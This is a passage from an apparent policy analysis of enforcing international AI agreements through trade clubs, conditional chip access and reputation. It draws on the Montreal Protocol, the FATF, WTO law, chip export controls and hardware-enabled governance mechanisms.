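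No group of governments has created the organization, but researchers still discuss the idea. One co-author was still presenting it in Harack (2024), *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, cites it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) keeps the certification of countries but changes the penalty, so that a country without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips. This is easier to administer, because a customs officer can recognize a crate of chips more easily than a product designed with AI.

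### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known environmental treaty with a trade club. UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties. A state that kept the limits without joining could ask for an exemption, so the penalty depended on a state's conduct as well as its membership.

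OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes a cleverer incentive for exporting countries to persuade their customers to join. The treaty measured a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so every such sale used up some of its own allowance.

By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, and every member of the United Nations has since done so. The parties have ended nearly all production of the original chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

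It is harder to say how much of this the trade rules achieved. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) reports that they were a major factor in South Korea's decision to join, since the country exported large numbers of refrigerators, cars and electronic goods. But the chemicals were also fairly easy to replace. DuPont, a major American producer, said in 1986 that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years if the incentives were right. The OECD cites case studies in which many American industries gave up the chemicals faster or more cheaply than they had predicted.

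Despite the threat of trade restrictions, China and India held out against joining the Montreal Protocol until its parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to phase out the chemicals. This suggests that a club is more likely to win over a large, reluctant country if it also offers some reward for joining.

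The treaty's parties have also had to deal with large countries that broke its limits after joining. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the deadline for ending production of the chemicals. The other parties allowed it to export them only to a few former Soviet states and tied financial help to its progress. Russia objected to the export restriction, but used foreign money to close the factories that made the chemicals by the end of 2000. This was a fairly easy case, because Russia's leaders had no strategic reason to keep making refrigerants and the country was short of cash.

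China was the source of a more recent violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used in foam, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced around half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell quickly. The other parties never restricted trade with China. The treaty's trade ban was aimed at states outside the treaty and did not automatically apply to a member whose factories were cheating. An AI club that copied the ban unchanged would do little to deter cheating by its own members, which is the breach that matters most.

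### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, enforces rules against money laundering and terrorist financing without a treaty. It audits countries against 40 recommendations and places those with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" of countries under extra monitoring or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Banks and investors do much of the enforcing by checking business with listed countries more closely or avoiding it.

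Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but caution that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure. Passing laws is also easier than making them work, and the FATF's 2022 report found that nearly all the countries it had assessed were only poor or moderate at getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering.

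FATF listing does seem to hurt the countries listed. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund study of emerging and developing economies by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. But an earlier study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general drop in bank flows to blacklisted countries. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries were more likely to bring their laws on terrorist financing up to the FATF's standard, partly because of pressure from banks.

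The FATF has been more lenient with powerful states. It has grey-listed some middle-sized economies, including Turkey in 2021, the United Arab Emirates in 2022 and South Africa in 2023, and all three made reforms and got off the list. In 2016 its auditors gave the United States the lowest possible rating on recording who really owns American companies, but the FATF did not list the country. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

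The FATF put Russia on its first blacklist in 2000, when Russia needed foreign capital and wanted to join the organization. Russia passed a money-laundering law the next year, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine also repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia, but the FATF decides by consensus and did not agree to do so in 2023 or 2024. An AI organization that needed the consent of its largest members would probably also struggle to blacklist China or the United States.

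### The EU AI Act and trade agreements

The European Union already makes access to its market conditional on AI safety rules. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules, and to fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

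This is a real penalty for companies that want European customers, but the Act would need substantial changes to enforce an agreement between states. Its rules apply to a developer and its model, regardless of whether the developer's home government is keeping a treaty. They exempt research and testing before a model goes on the market, and they exclude systems meant only for military, defence or national-security use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions in other countries' rules. A government could therefore train a model far above an agreed cap and keep it for its own use without having any obligations under the Act.

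The EU could pass a law closing its market to AI companies from any country in breach of an agreement. Its experience with aviation suggests how a major power might respond. In 2012 the EU began to require every airline that used its airports to buy carbon permits for the whole flight. China told its airlines not to comply and held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress passed a law letting the government forbid American airlines from taking part. In November 2012 the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents. In August 2025 President Trump similarly threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and to restrict chip exports to them.

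Trade agreements could carry AI conditions too, but few do. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, counted 18 that have some provision for AI. They also cite a World Trade Organization (WTO) report that found only 2 percent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had any explicit AI provision by October 2025. The first agreement with a separate article on AI, between Australia and Singapore in 2020, is typical in that the parties agree to try to cooperate and neither can penalize the other for failing to.

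Kushe and Mugdha want future agreements to set dates for making such promises binding, create a joint committee that could carry out audits, and include a duty to report AI safety incidents. Some existing clauses might hinder enforcement. Several agreements forbid governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of market access, but an inspector checking compliance with an AI limit might need to see code.

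Governments can write much stronger terms. In the trade agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised to match certain American trade restrictions on third countries, or agree on a timetable for doing so. Trager and colleagues want a similar rule, under which a country must help with enforcement to keep its own access. The agreement also shows that such a rule is easiest to impose on a smaller country that badly needs the market.

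### World trade law

Both a club tariff and an import ban would conflict with basic WTO rules. A WTO member must normally give all other members the same treatment, keep its tariffs below agreed limits and avoid import bans. A government that broke these rules to enforce an AI agreement would need an exception.

The general exceptions allow measures "necessary" to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection for domestic industry. To decide what is necessary, WTO judges consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that import controls based on international AI standards would probably pass if they reduced the risk. A flat tariff on clothing and steel would be harder to justify, because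 it would serve AI safety only by putting pressure on a government.

A dispute over shrimp is a close precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but ruled against how the United States had applied it. The United States had negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries, and it had refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if they were caught with turtle-safe nets. After the United States made the scheme more flexible and negotiated more widely, the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001. So a state can sometimes restrict a product because of how foreigners produce it, even when the product itself looks the same. But certifying whole countries is legally risky if a careful producer in an uncertified country has no way to qualify.

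The security exception is broader. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of this exception against Ukraine, but held that panels could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that its steel and aluminium tariffs qualified. A secret training run that threatened other countries' security might well count as an emergency, but a neighbour's refusal to join an AI club probably would not.

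Nordhaus thought it unwise to fit a flat tariff into the existing exceptions and proposed amending trade law to permit it. Amending the equal-treatment rule requires every WTO member to agree, so China or the United States could block the change. A waiver formally needs the approval of three quarters of the members. They granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, under which participating countries refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. The simplest solution is for the parties to an AI agreement to accept the trade penalties in the agreement and promise not to challenge them. This would cover a party that cheated, but not a state that never joined.

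WTO law is not a strong obstacle in practice. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, so a state that loses a case can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. Legality still matters to governments that want others to join them. Japan or Brazil can more easily impose a costly tariff on China if their lawyers can say it is legal.

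### AI hidden inside products

A customs laboratory can identify a refrigerant, but AI may leave no trace in a product. A car whose engineers used a forbidden AI model looks the same as any other car, and a company can send software or a model's answers across a border without passing through customs. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so a ban on buying them would cost the developers little and would be hard to enforce.

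The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a version of this problem. Article 4 required them to decide by 1994 whether they could restrict trade in products made with the banned chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided it was not feasible. Restricting products made with AI would be even harder, because nearly every complex product may soon be designed partly with AI.

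Trager and colleagues point to systems that track timber from certified forests through every stage of production, and to techniques for marking digital files with their origin. These help an honest supplier show where its products came from. They are much less effective against a supplier that removes the mark or doesn't disclose which model its engineers used.

A better reply is that a club can impose a flat tariff without finding the AI, because a customs officer needs to know only which country a shipment came from. Exporters can disguise the origin by sending goods through a third country, but customs services have long experience with this fraud. The club still has to establish that the country broke the agreement, which is a job for inspectors and intelligence agencies.

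The other half of the objection is that AI is too valuable to give up. Manufacturers once made a similar argument about CFCs. In 1987, $28 billion a year of American goods and services and $128 billion of installed equipment involved CFCs, and industry insisted that no affordable alternative existed. Buyers in an AI club would not have to give up AI, because they could use models from certified countries. This works if the club's models are the best available or nearly as good. European companies could do without Chinese models more easily than American ones, so a club that tried to exclude the United States would be much harder on its members.

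The comparison with CFCs does not apply to a government that wants a forbidden model for its own use. A factory outside the Montreal Protocol made refrigerants to sell, so it lost much of the benefit when it lost its customers. A state could use a powerful model for weapons design, intelligence or further AI research without exporting anything, so the club's members would have to cut off enough other trade to outweigh that advantage.

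A rough calculation suggests that modest tariffs would not be enough to hold a great power to an AI agreement. China exported about $3.6 trillion of goods in 2024. If every other country charged a 10 percent tariff, the highest that Nordhaus tried, and Chinese exporters absorbed all of it without losing any sales, the cost would be about $360 billion a year, or 2 percent of China's GDP. The same tariff on American goods would cost about 0.7 percent of US GDP. Losses this large might well keep a government from breaking an agreement that it found only mildly inconvenient, but a government that expected a lead in AI to decide the balance of power would probably pay. Much higher tariffs or a complete trade ban would hurt more, but they would amount to economic sanctions against a great power, and the states that imposed them would suffer heavily too.

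## The case for making chip access conditional

Cutting off a state's supply of AI chips makes it harder to do work that an AI agreement forbids, whereas tariffs penalize the state but leave it able to carry on. Under a chip-access condition, suppliers provide chips, chipmaking tools or rented compute only to states that keep an agreement. This requires cooperation from fewer governments than a trade club does, because the firms that the chip supply chain depends on are based in only a few countries.

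### Why chips are easier to control than the rest of AI

AI developers need data, algorithms, researchers and compute. A thief can copy an algorithm or a trained model for almost nothing, and researchers can move abroad. Chips, however, are physical goods that someone has to make, ship and install in a building with a large power supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that governments can therefore detect compute, measure it and deny it to others, which is much harder with data, algorithms or finished models.

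Fewer firms supply AI chips than nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear exports, restricts dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three firms. Controls on the most advanced AI chips can also exclude ordinary electronics, since those chips are about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

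Belfield adds that these chips are hard to stockpile. Each generation is so much better than the last that a company has to keep buying to stay competitive, so the supplier keeps some leverage after a sale. This argument holds in a race but is weaker under an agreement, because if other countries have stopped at a cap, a violator can pass them using its old chips until those wear out.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach that limit. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours. Epoch AI attributes some 1.1 million frontier AI chips to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A country with that many could complete a forbidden run even if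 it were cut off from new chips. The cutoff would still limit how many more runs it could complete and how widely it could use the resulting model, because running a model also takes chips.

Better algorithms weaken the control further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model trained at the cap would take about 4 percent as much compute three years later, which 16 H100s could supply in under a month. This is why the MIRI draft also bans research into better training methods.

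### Reward, penalty and throttling

Governments that control the supply of chips can provide them as a reward for joining an agreement, cut them off as a penalty for breaking it, or restrict them ("throttling") before any agreement exists in order to get a rival to negotiate.

Offering access to chips has worked on at least one importer. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment while it was seeking American chips, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. These concessions distanced G42 from China but did not limit AI, and the United Arab Emirates had no comparable chips of its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended placing countries in tiers and using chips as leverage for deals with states that both Washington and Beijing want as partners.

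Cutting off access to chips punishes a state only if it already has that access, so an enforcer that wants to be able to punish a breach later has to sell the state chips, or at least rent it compute, in the meantime. But access offered as a reward is most attractive to a state that cannot get chips now.

### Three proposals compared

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and proposes three linked commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep non-members from undercutting them. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The MIRI draft is the strictest. A MIRI post about countries that refuse to join and the notes on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain parts of it.

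| Clause | O'Keefe | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a country must do | Regulate frontier AI to common safety standards | Have AI regulation that an international agency certifies | Ban training above 10^24 operations and put all but the smallest chip clusters under monitoring |
| Who can buy chips | Members | Certified countries | Parties by default; outsiders almost never |
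| Chipmaking tools | Members coordinate export controls | Suppliers keep and strengthen today's controls | Every sale needs American and Chinese consent |
| Rented compute | Controls could extend to large amounts | Providers report large jobs | Outsiders may rent monitored chips, unless the parties ban it |
| What members gain | Chips, and a choice of AI access, technical help or cash | Chips, and a share in research and its benefits | Chips, and use of the coalition's computing clusters |
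| Penalty | Expulsion, with the loss of chips and AI software | No more large chip purchases until the country complies | Sanctions, then cyberattacks and seizure of hardware |
| China's place | Left open | Probably outside at first | Founding member with a veto |

O'Keefe pays the most attention to why a country would want to join. Regulation is costly and the leading countries will get most of the gains from AI by default, so benefit-sharing compensates the others. But a country could accept chips and models, then leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe thinks the plan would work best if private companies develop most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. If governments build the models themselves, the plan has the same weakness as the trade club's certificates.

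Belfield's version gives countries a clearer way to regain access. A country loses access when the agency finds that it does not meet the standards, and members reassess once it does. The suppliers would prepare in stages. They would first create a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number, and it could begin with reports from six companies. They would then track who holds each chip and audit some at random. They would withhold chips from uncertified countries only in the last stage. Belfield expects complaints that this divides the world into countries that are allowed to have powerful AI and countries that are not, as the NPT does for nuclear weapons.

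The nuclear precedent is less encouraging when a state is determined to resist. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In response, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, apart from the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. India refused. The restrictions made its nuclear programme slower and more expensive, and by the mid-2000s its reactors were short of uranium, but it kept its weapons. In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the group to exempt it in exchange for inspections of its civilian facilities only.

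Under the MIRI draft, the parties would approve chip sales to each other by default, but every sale of chipmaking tools would need the consensus of an Executive Council. The notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain that chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more. A country could join, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw. The council could also cap the world's annual chip production so that nobody stockpiles chips for a later rush to develop AI.

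The council would start with only two members, the United States and China. Each could block the other's purchases of chipmaking tools and veto chip shipments that the treaty's technical body had approved. This would let an injured state impose a penalty alone, whereas a veto usually protects the violator, as it does at the UN Security Council. China could also limit American chip production by stopping ASML from selling a lithography machine to Intel. Neither of the other proposals gives China comparable power over the United States, so the MIRI draft is the most even-handed of the three and probably the hardest to get through the US Senate.

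### Throttling China to get an agreement

After the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. A year and a half earlier, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they had proposed that the two countries jointly back a single laboratory, so their aim is cooperation rather than an American victory.

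An example shows why the chip restriction has to depend on what China does. Suppose China values racing at 10 with American chips and 6 without them, and values keeping an agreed limit at 8 with the chips and 4 without them. It races if it gets the chips whatever it does, because 10 is more than 8, and also if it never gets them, because 6 is more than 4. It keeps the limit only if getting the chips depends on doing so, because keeping the limit with chips (8) is then better for it than racing without them (6).

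The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difficulty with Amodei's proposal to keep the export controls even if China agreed to slow down. The controls would protect the American lead if China cheated, which may be a good reason to keep them, but they would give China no reason to comply.

The example also shows why the terms matter. If the agreement would keep it in second place permanently, China might value compliance at only 5 even with the chips, and would rather race without them. A shared cap on training runs avoids part of this problem because the follower can eventually reach the cap too, but it does not equalise the number of chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and argues that it will increasingly speed up research as AI improves. China would probably ask for some of that gap to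 close, so the chips would be one of the terms of the agreement as well as an incentive to reach it.

A determined major power might value racing without American chips at 9, either because it expects to make good chips itself or because it thinks falling behind would be disastrous. No offer of chips would then be enough. Throttling also seems likely to strengthen the first reason over time, since a country that has lost its chip supply has more incentive to develop its own.

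The United States already withholds its best chips and tightened its controls again in November 2026. Each restriction it imposes outside a negotiation leaves it with less to threaten, though it can later offer to lift the restriction. Throttling could also widen the American lead, which would give the United States less reason to want the agreement that throttling was supposed to produce.

Many American analysts oppose offering China access to chips in negotiations at all. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued before the Beijing summit that the United States should reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments, as it had in 2024 (Singer (2026)). At the two countries' first AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate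 to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that talks between the two countries cover shared technical problems and leave out export controls (MacCarthy and Schonander (2026)). This is sensible advice for a modest exchange of information. An agreement to limit AI would require China to give up much more, and its position in Geneva suggests that it would ask for chips in return.

### What suppliers can switch off, and on again

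An enforcer needs measures it can reverse, because a violator has little reason to comply if the penalty will continue anyway. The readiness ratings below mostly follow Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. The times are rough estimates.

| Instrument | If the supplier withdraws it | How soon it can be restored | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Work stops within hours or days | The same day | In use |
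| Export licences for chips | New shipments stop, but delivered chips keep working | Weeks to months | In use |
| Chipmaking tools | Factories cannot expand, but installed machines keep working | Months to years | In use |
| Servicing and spare parts | Installed machines gradually produce less | Weeks, if the customer still wants the help | In use |
| Location checks | No direct effect; they reveal chips that someone has moved | Not applicable | Software versions need engineering work; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
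| Chips with renewable permission | Chips slow down or stop when permission expires | At the next renewal | Needs research, then years to spread |

Access to rented compute is the easiest kind to reverse. Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their terms, and the chips never leave the supplier's control. However, a customer can divide its work among several providers or move to a country with weaker rules. Providers could verify their customers' identities, as banks do, but Ansari says such checks need more engineering because the providers would have to share information. Suspending accounts also doesn't affect chips that the violator owns. An enforcer might therefore prefer that a rival rent chips, but a rival that fears being cut off would rather buy them.

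A government can stop or resume issuing export licences within a day, but this affects only future deliveries. Withholding chipmaking tools takes longest to have an effect because a factory can use the ones it has for years, though complicated machines also need parts, software and visiting engineers. In October 2022 the United States restricted American support for advanced Chinese chip factories, and American toolmakers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese manufacturer, within days. The company kept operating and bought more Chinese equipment. A supplier can send its engineers back, but by then the customer may have replaced its machines.

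Location checks would help a supplier enforce the other measures. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026, would make such checks compulsory.

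Chips that need a regularly renewed cryptographic licence would give an enforcer the most control, because it could restrict chips it had already sold. Without a current licence, a chip would slow down or stop. In a design that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. Another design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The basic idea has a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Making the licensing system withstand a government that owns the chip and has a laboratory is much harder, and nobody has built a working prototype that does.

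Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop metering and similar features, which would take another four years to spread widely. If firms started in April 2026, the features would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and colleagues think modifying existing chips could take one or two years if the parties already knew where the chips were. On either estimate, an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely on licences, cloud accounts and inspectors.

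The political obstacle may be larger than the technical one. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the features existed and argued publicly that chips should have no kill switches. A country that buys chips that need renewed permission to run gives the licensor a hold over much of its economy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) offers a partial solution, in which chips could require several states to approve a large training run. The United States could then not authorise its own runs alone, but if every state must approve, any one of them could block all the others. Ansari rates such shared control as speculative.

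A cruder option is to sell chips that connect to each other only slowly, which makes it harder to combine thousands of them for training. Belfield suggests suppliers could offer these to countries that don't qualify for normal chips. Developers have since become better at training across distant data centres, and Ansari doubts the restriction would stay useful for long.

### Selling chips to create dependence

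Nvidia and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argue instead that the United States should sell China chips somewhat less advanced than its best. In their view, Chinese developers would then keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei would lose the customers and revenue it needs to improve its own chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

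In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that a country gains influence over a trading partner when the partner would find it hard to replace the trade. On this view, continued sales increase that influence and an embargo uses it up. The American chip controls of October 2022 seem to have had the effect Hirschman would have predicted. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, which is sceptical of selling chips to China, agrees that the controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

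Critics reply that China's drive for chip independence is much older than the export controls. In December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment expected China to make its companies keep using Huawei's chips and to let foreign chips fill the gaps. China's conduct fits this fairly well. By September 2025, its internet regulator had told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. When the United States approved sales of more powerful chips to China that December, Chinese officials reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidies (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). Sacks himself acknowledged that month that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted independence.

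This is a serious problem for the dependence argument, because the influence Hirschman described requires a buyer that lets itself become dependent. China's leaders can see the plan, since Lutnick announced it on television. The chips are also useful as soon as they arrive, so if China later broke an AI agreement, it would still have the chips it had bought. An open letter whose signatories included Matt Pottinger, who helped design China policy in Trump's first term, called the H20 sales a strategic misstep, according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025).

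The more important weakness for enforcement is that the sellers set no condition on AI. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December it set its share at 25 percent for stronger chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the United States got little in return for chips China didn't even want. Leverage from dependence also has to be used at some point. That would mean ordering Nvidia to abandon a market it had spent years building, so Nvidia, which makes the dependence argument, would bear much of the cost.

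A chip-access condition could still borrow from the case for selling chips. If the United States allowed limited sales or rentals under an AI agreement, it could stop them after a breach, a penalty that isn't available under a complete embargo. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American policy as still undecided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly.

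### Are chips worth bargaining over?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects to withholding chips and to trading them, because both policies assume that chips will remain a chokepoint. Smugglers already evade the controls through third countries, and developers are learning to do more with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model that was much cheaper than its American rivals. Chatham House also thinks that countries will gain more from spreading AI through their economies than from having the best model. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on training compute, checks on cloud customers and restrictions on what people can ask a model to do.

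The point about efficiency is the strongest of these, and the falling compute requirement in the MIRI draft supports it. But better algorithms also help whoever has more chips, so extra chips are still useful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. Spreading AI through an economy also takes chips, because every answer a model gives uses computing power. The recommended layers also depend on compute, except for the restrictions on queries, which a government would not apply to its own secret model.

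Another critique, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces the American chip controls partly to the idea of governing AI through compute, which came to focus mainly on China. This history makes it harder to present conditional chip access as a neutral rule. Chinese officials have seen the United States use chip controls to stay ahead, and would need some reason to believe that the controls now had another purpose.

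The offer would also have to include something that China wants. China's small orders for the H200 suggest that it would accept few limits on its AI in exchange for slightly outdated chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms need to make their own AI chips. China would probably value memory and chipmaking tools more than finished chips, but they would also help it do without American supplies, and a supplier could not take back a working factory if China broke the agreement. An enforcer would therefore prefer to offer rented compute, which it can switch off the same day. For the same reason, a government that expects to be punished one day would be unwise to accept a lasting limit on its AI in exchange for rented compute.

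## The case for reputation: a state that cheats is trusted less later

A government has to decide to punish a violator by imposing a tariff, stopping chip sales or resuming an AI race, and it has to accept some of the resulting harm. Damage to the violator's reputation requires no such decision. If China broke an AI agreement, other governments would expect less of its next promise, and China could not easily retaliate against that loss of trust. The political scientist Robert Keohane, quoted in *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation*, called reputation "a crucial resource" for a government that values its ability to make agreements.

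Reputation is central to the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008), which assumes that states are selfish and have no particular respect for the law. In Thompson's summary of the argument, states comply because they fear that others will stop cooperating, fear punishment, or need to look trustworthy to find partners later.

### How a breach raises the price of the next agreement

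In Guzman's theory, a state's reputation is what others predict about its compliance with legal obligations, based on its past conduct. After a breach, partners expect less compliance and may ask for more in return, insist on stricter inspections or refuse to deal.

Suppose other governments see an 80 percent chance that a state is reliable, and think that reliable states break 5 percent of their agreements while unreliable ones break half. After one clear breach, the chance that this state is reliable falls to

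(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.29.

After a state breaks an agreement, the chance that it will keep its next one falls from 86 to 63 percent. If a partner gains 10 when the state complies and loses 20 when it cheats, the breach lowers the next agreement's expected value to the partner from 5.8 to −1.1. The state then has to offer something extra to get the partner to sign.

Guzman expects the loss of reputation to depend on how serious the breach was, what reasons the state had, how many others know about it and how clear the rule was. Clarity makes a large difference in the example. If the rule is so vague that reliable states would do the same thing 30 percent of the time, sincerely believing it was allowed, the chance that this state is reliable falls only from 80 to 71 percent. The loss matters more to a state that expects to need many agreements.

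The reputational loss from cheating can never exceed the value of the later agreements it puts at risk. In *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002), Guzman accepted that international law probably has the least effect where the stakes are highest, and he gave arms control as one example.

### Separate reputations and short-lived governments

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, object that a state has many reputations. In their example, a teenager builds a website badly. Someone who has just met him might stop trusting him with anything, but a neighbour who has relied on him for years would conclude that he can't program and still let him look after the house.

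By this reasoning, a breach lowers expectations only for other agreements that face the same kinds of pressure as the broken one and that the violator values no more highly. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States was behind on its UN dues but had paid its NATO bills, and NATO officials had no reason to worry.

If China broke a minor agreement on AI testing standards, other states would learn little about whether it would keep a treaty it considered vital. But if it broke an AI limit it had described as essential to its survival, they would have reason to doubt its lesser promises on technology and security as well.

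Downs and Jones also distinguish reputation from coercion. A government that has lost confidence in a partner cuts back where it would suffer most from another breach, while a government that wants to force a change cuts back where that will hurt the violator most. If the United States discovered a secret Chinese training run, refusing to share safety research would be a reputational response, and a tariff on Chinese steel would be coercion. Much of what people call reputational damage is actually the use of one of the other tools, with the same costs and risk of retaliation.

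Guzman replies that a breach affects a state's reputation most for similar agreements and less for others, because any breach suggests that the government cares less about the future. Brewster (2009) doubts this in *The limits of reputation on compliance*. For example, a newly elected Green party might break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, yet comply with environmental treaties better than the previous government did.

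Brewster's larger objection is that the reputation belongs to the state, while the government that decides whether to cheat may soon be out of office. If a breach does a country 5 units of harm a year for 20 years, the total is 100, but a leader with two years left will be in office for only 10 of those units. By this argument, reputation might restrain Xi Jinping, who faces no term limit, more than an American president in a final term, though autocrats can be just as short-sighted when they fear losing power.

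A new government may also be able to repair the damage to its state's reputation easily, depending on whom foreigners blame. Brewster considers the detention of suspected terrorists at Guantánamo Bay. If foreigners blamed the Bush administration, the next president could restore trust fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, it would take several elections. If they blamed the president's wide powers in wartime, trust might not recover without a constitutional change, and no single president would have much reason to try.

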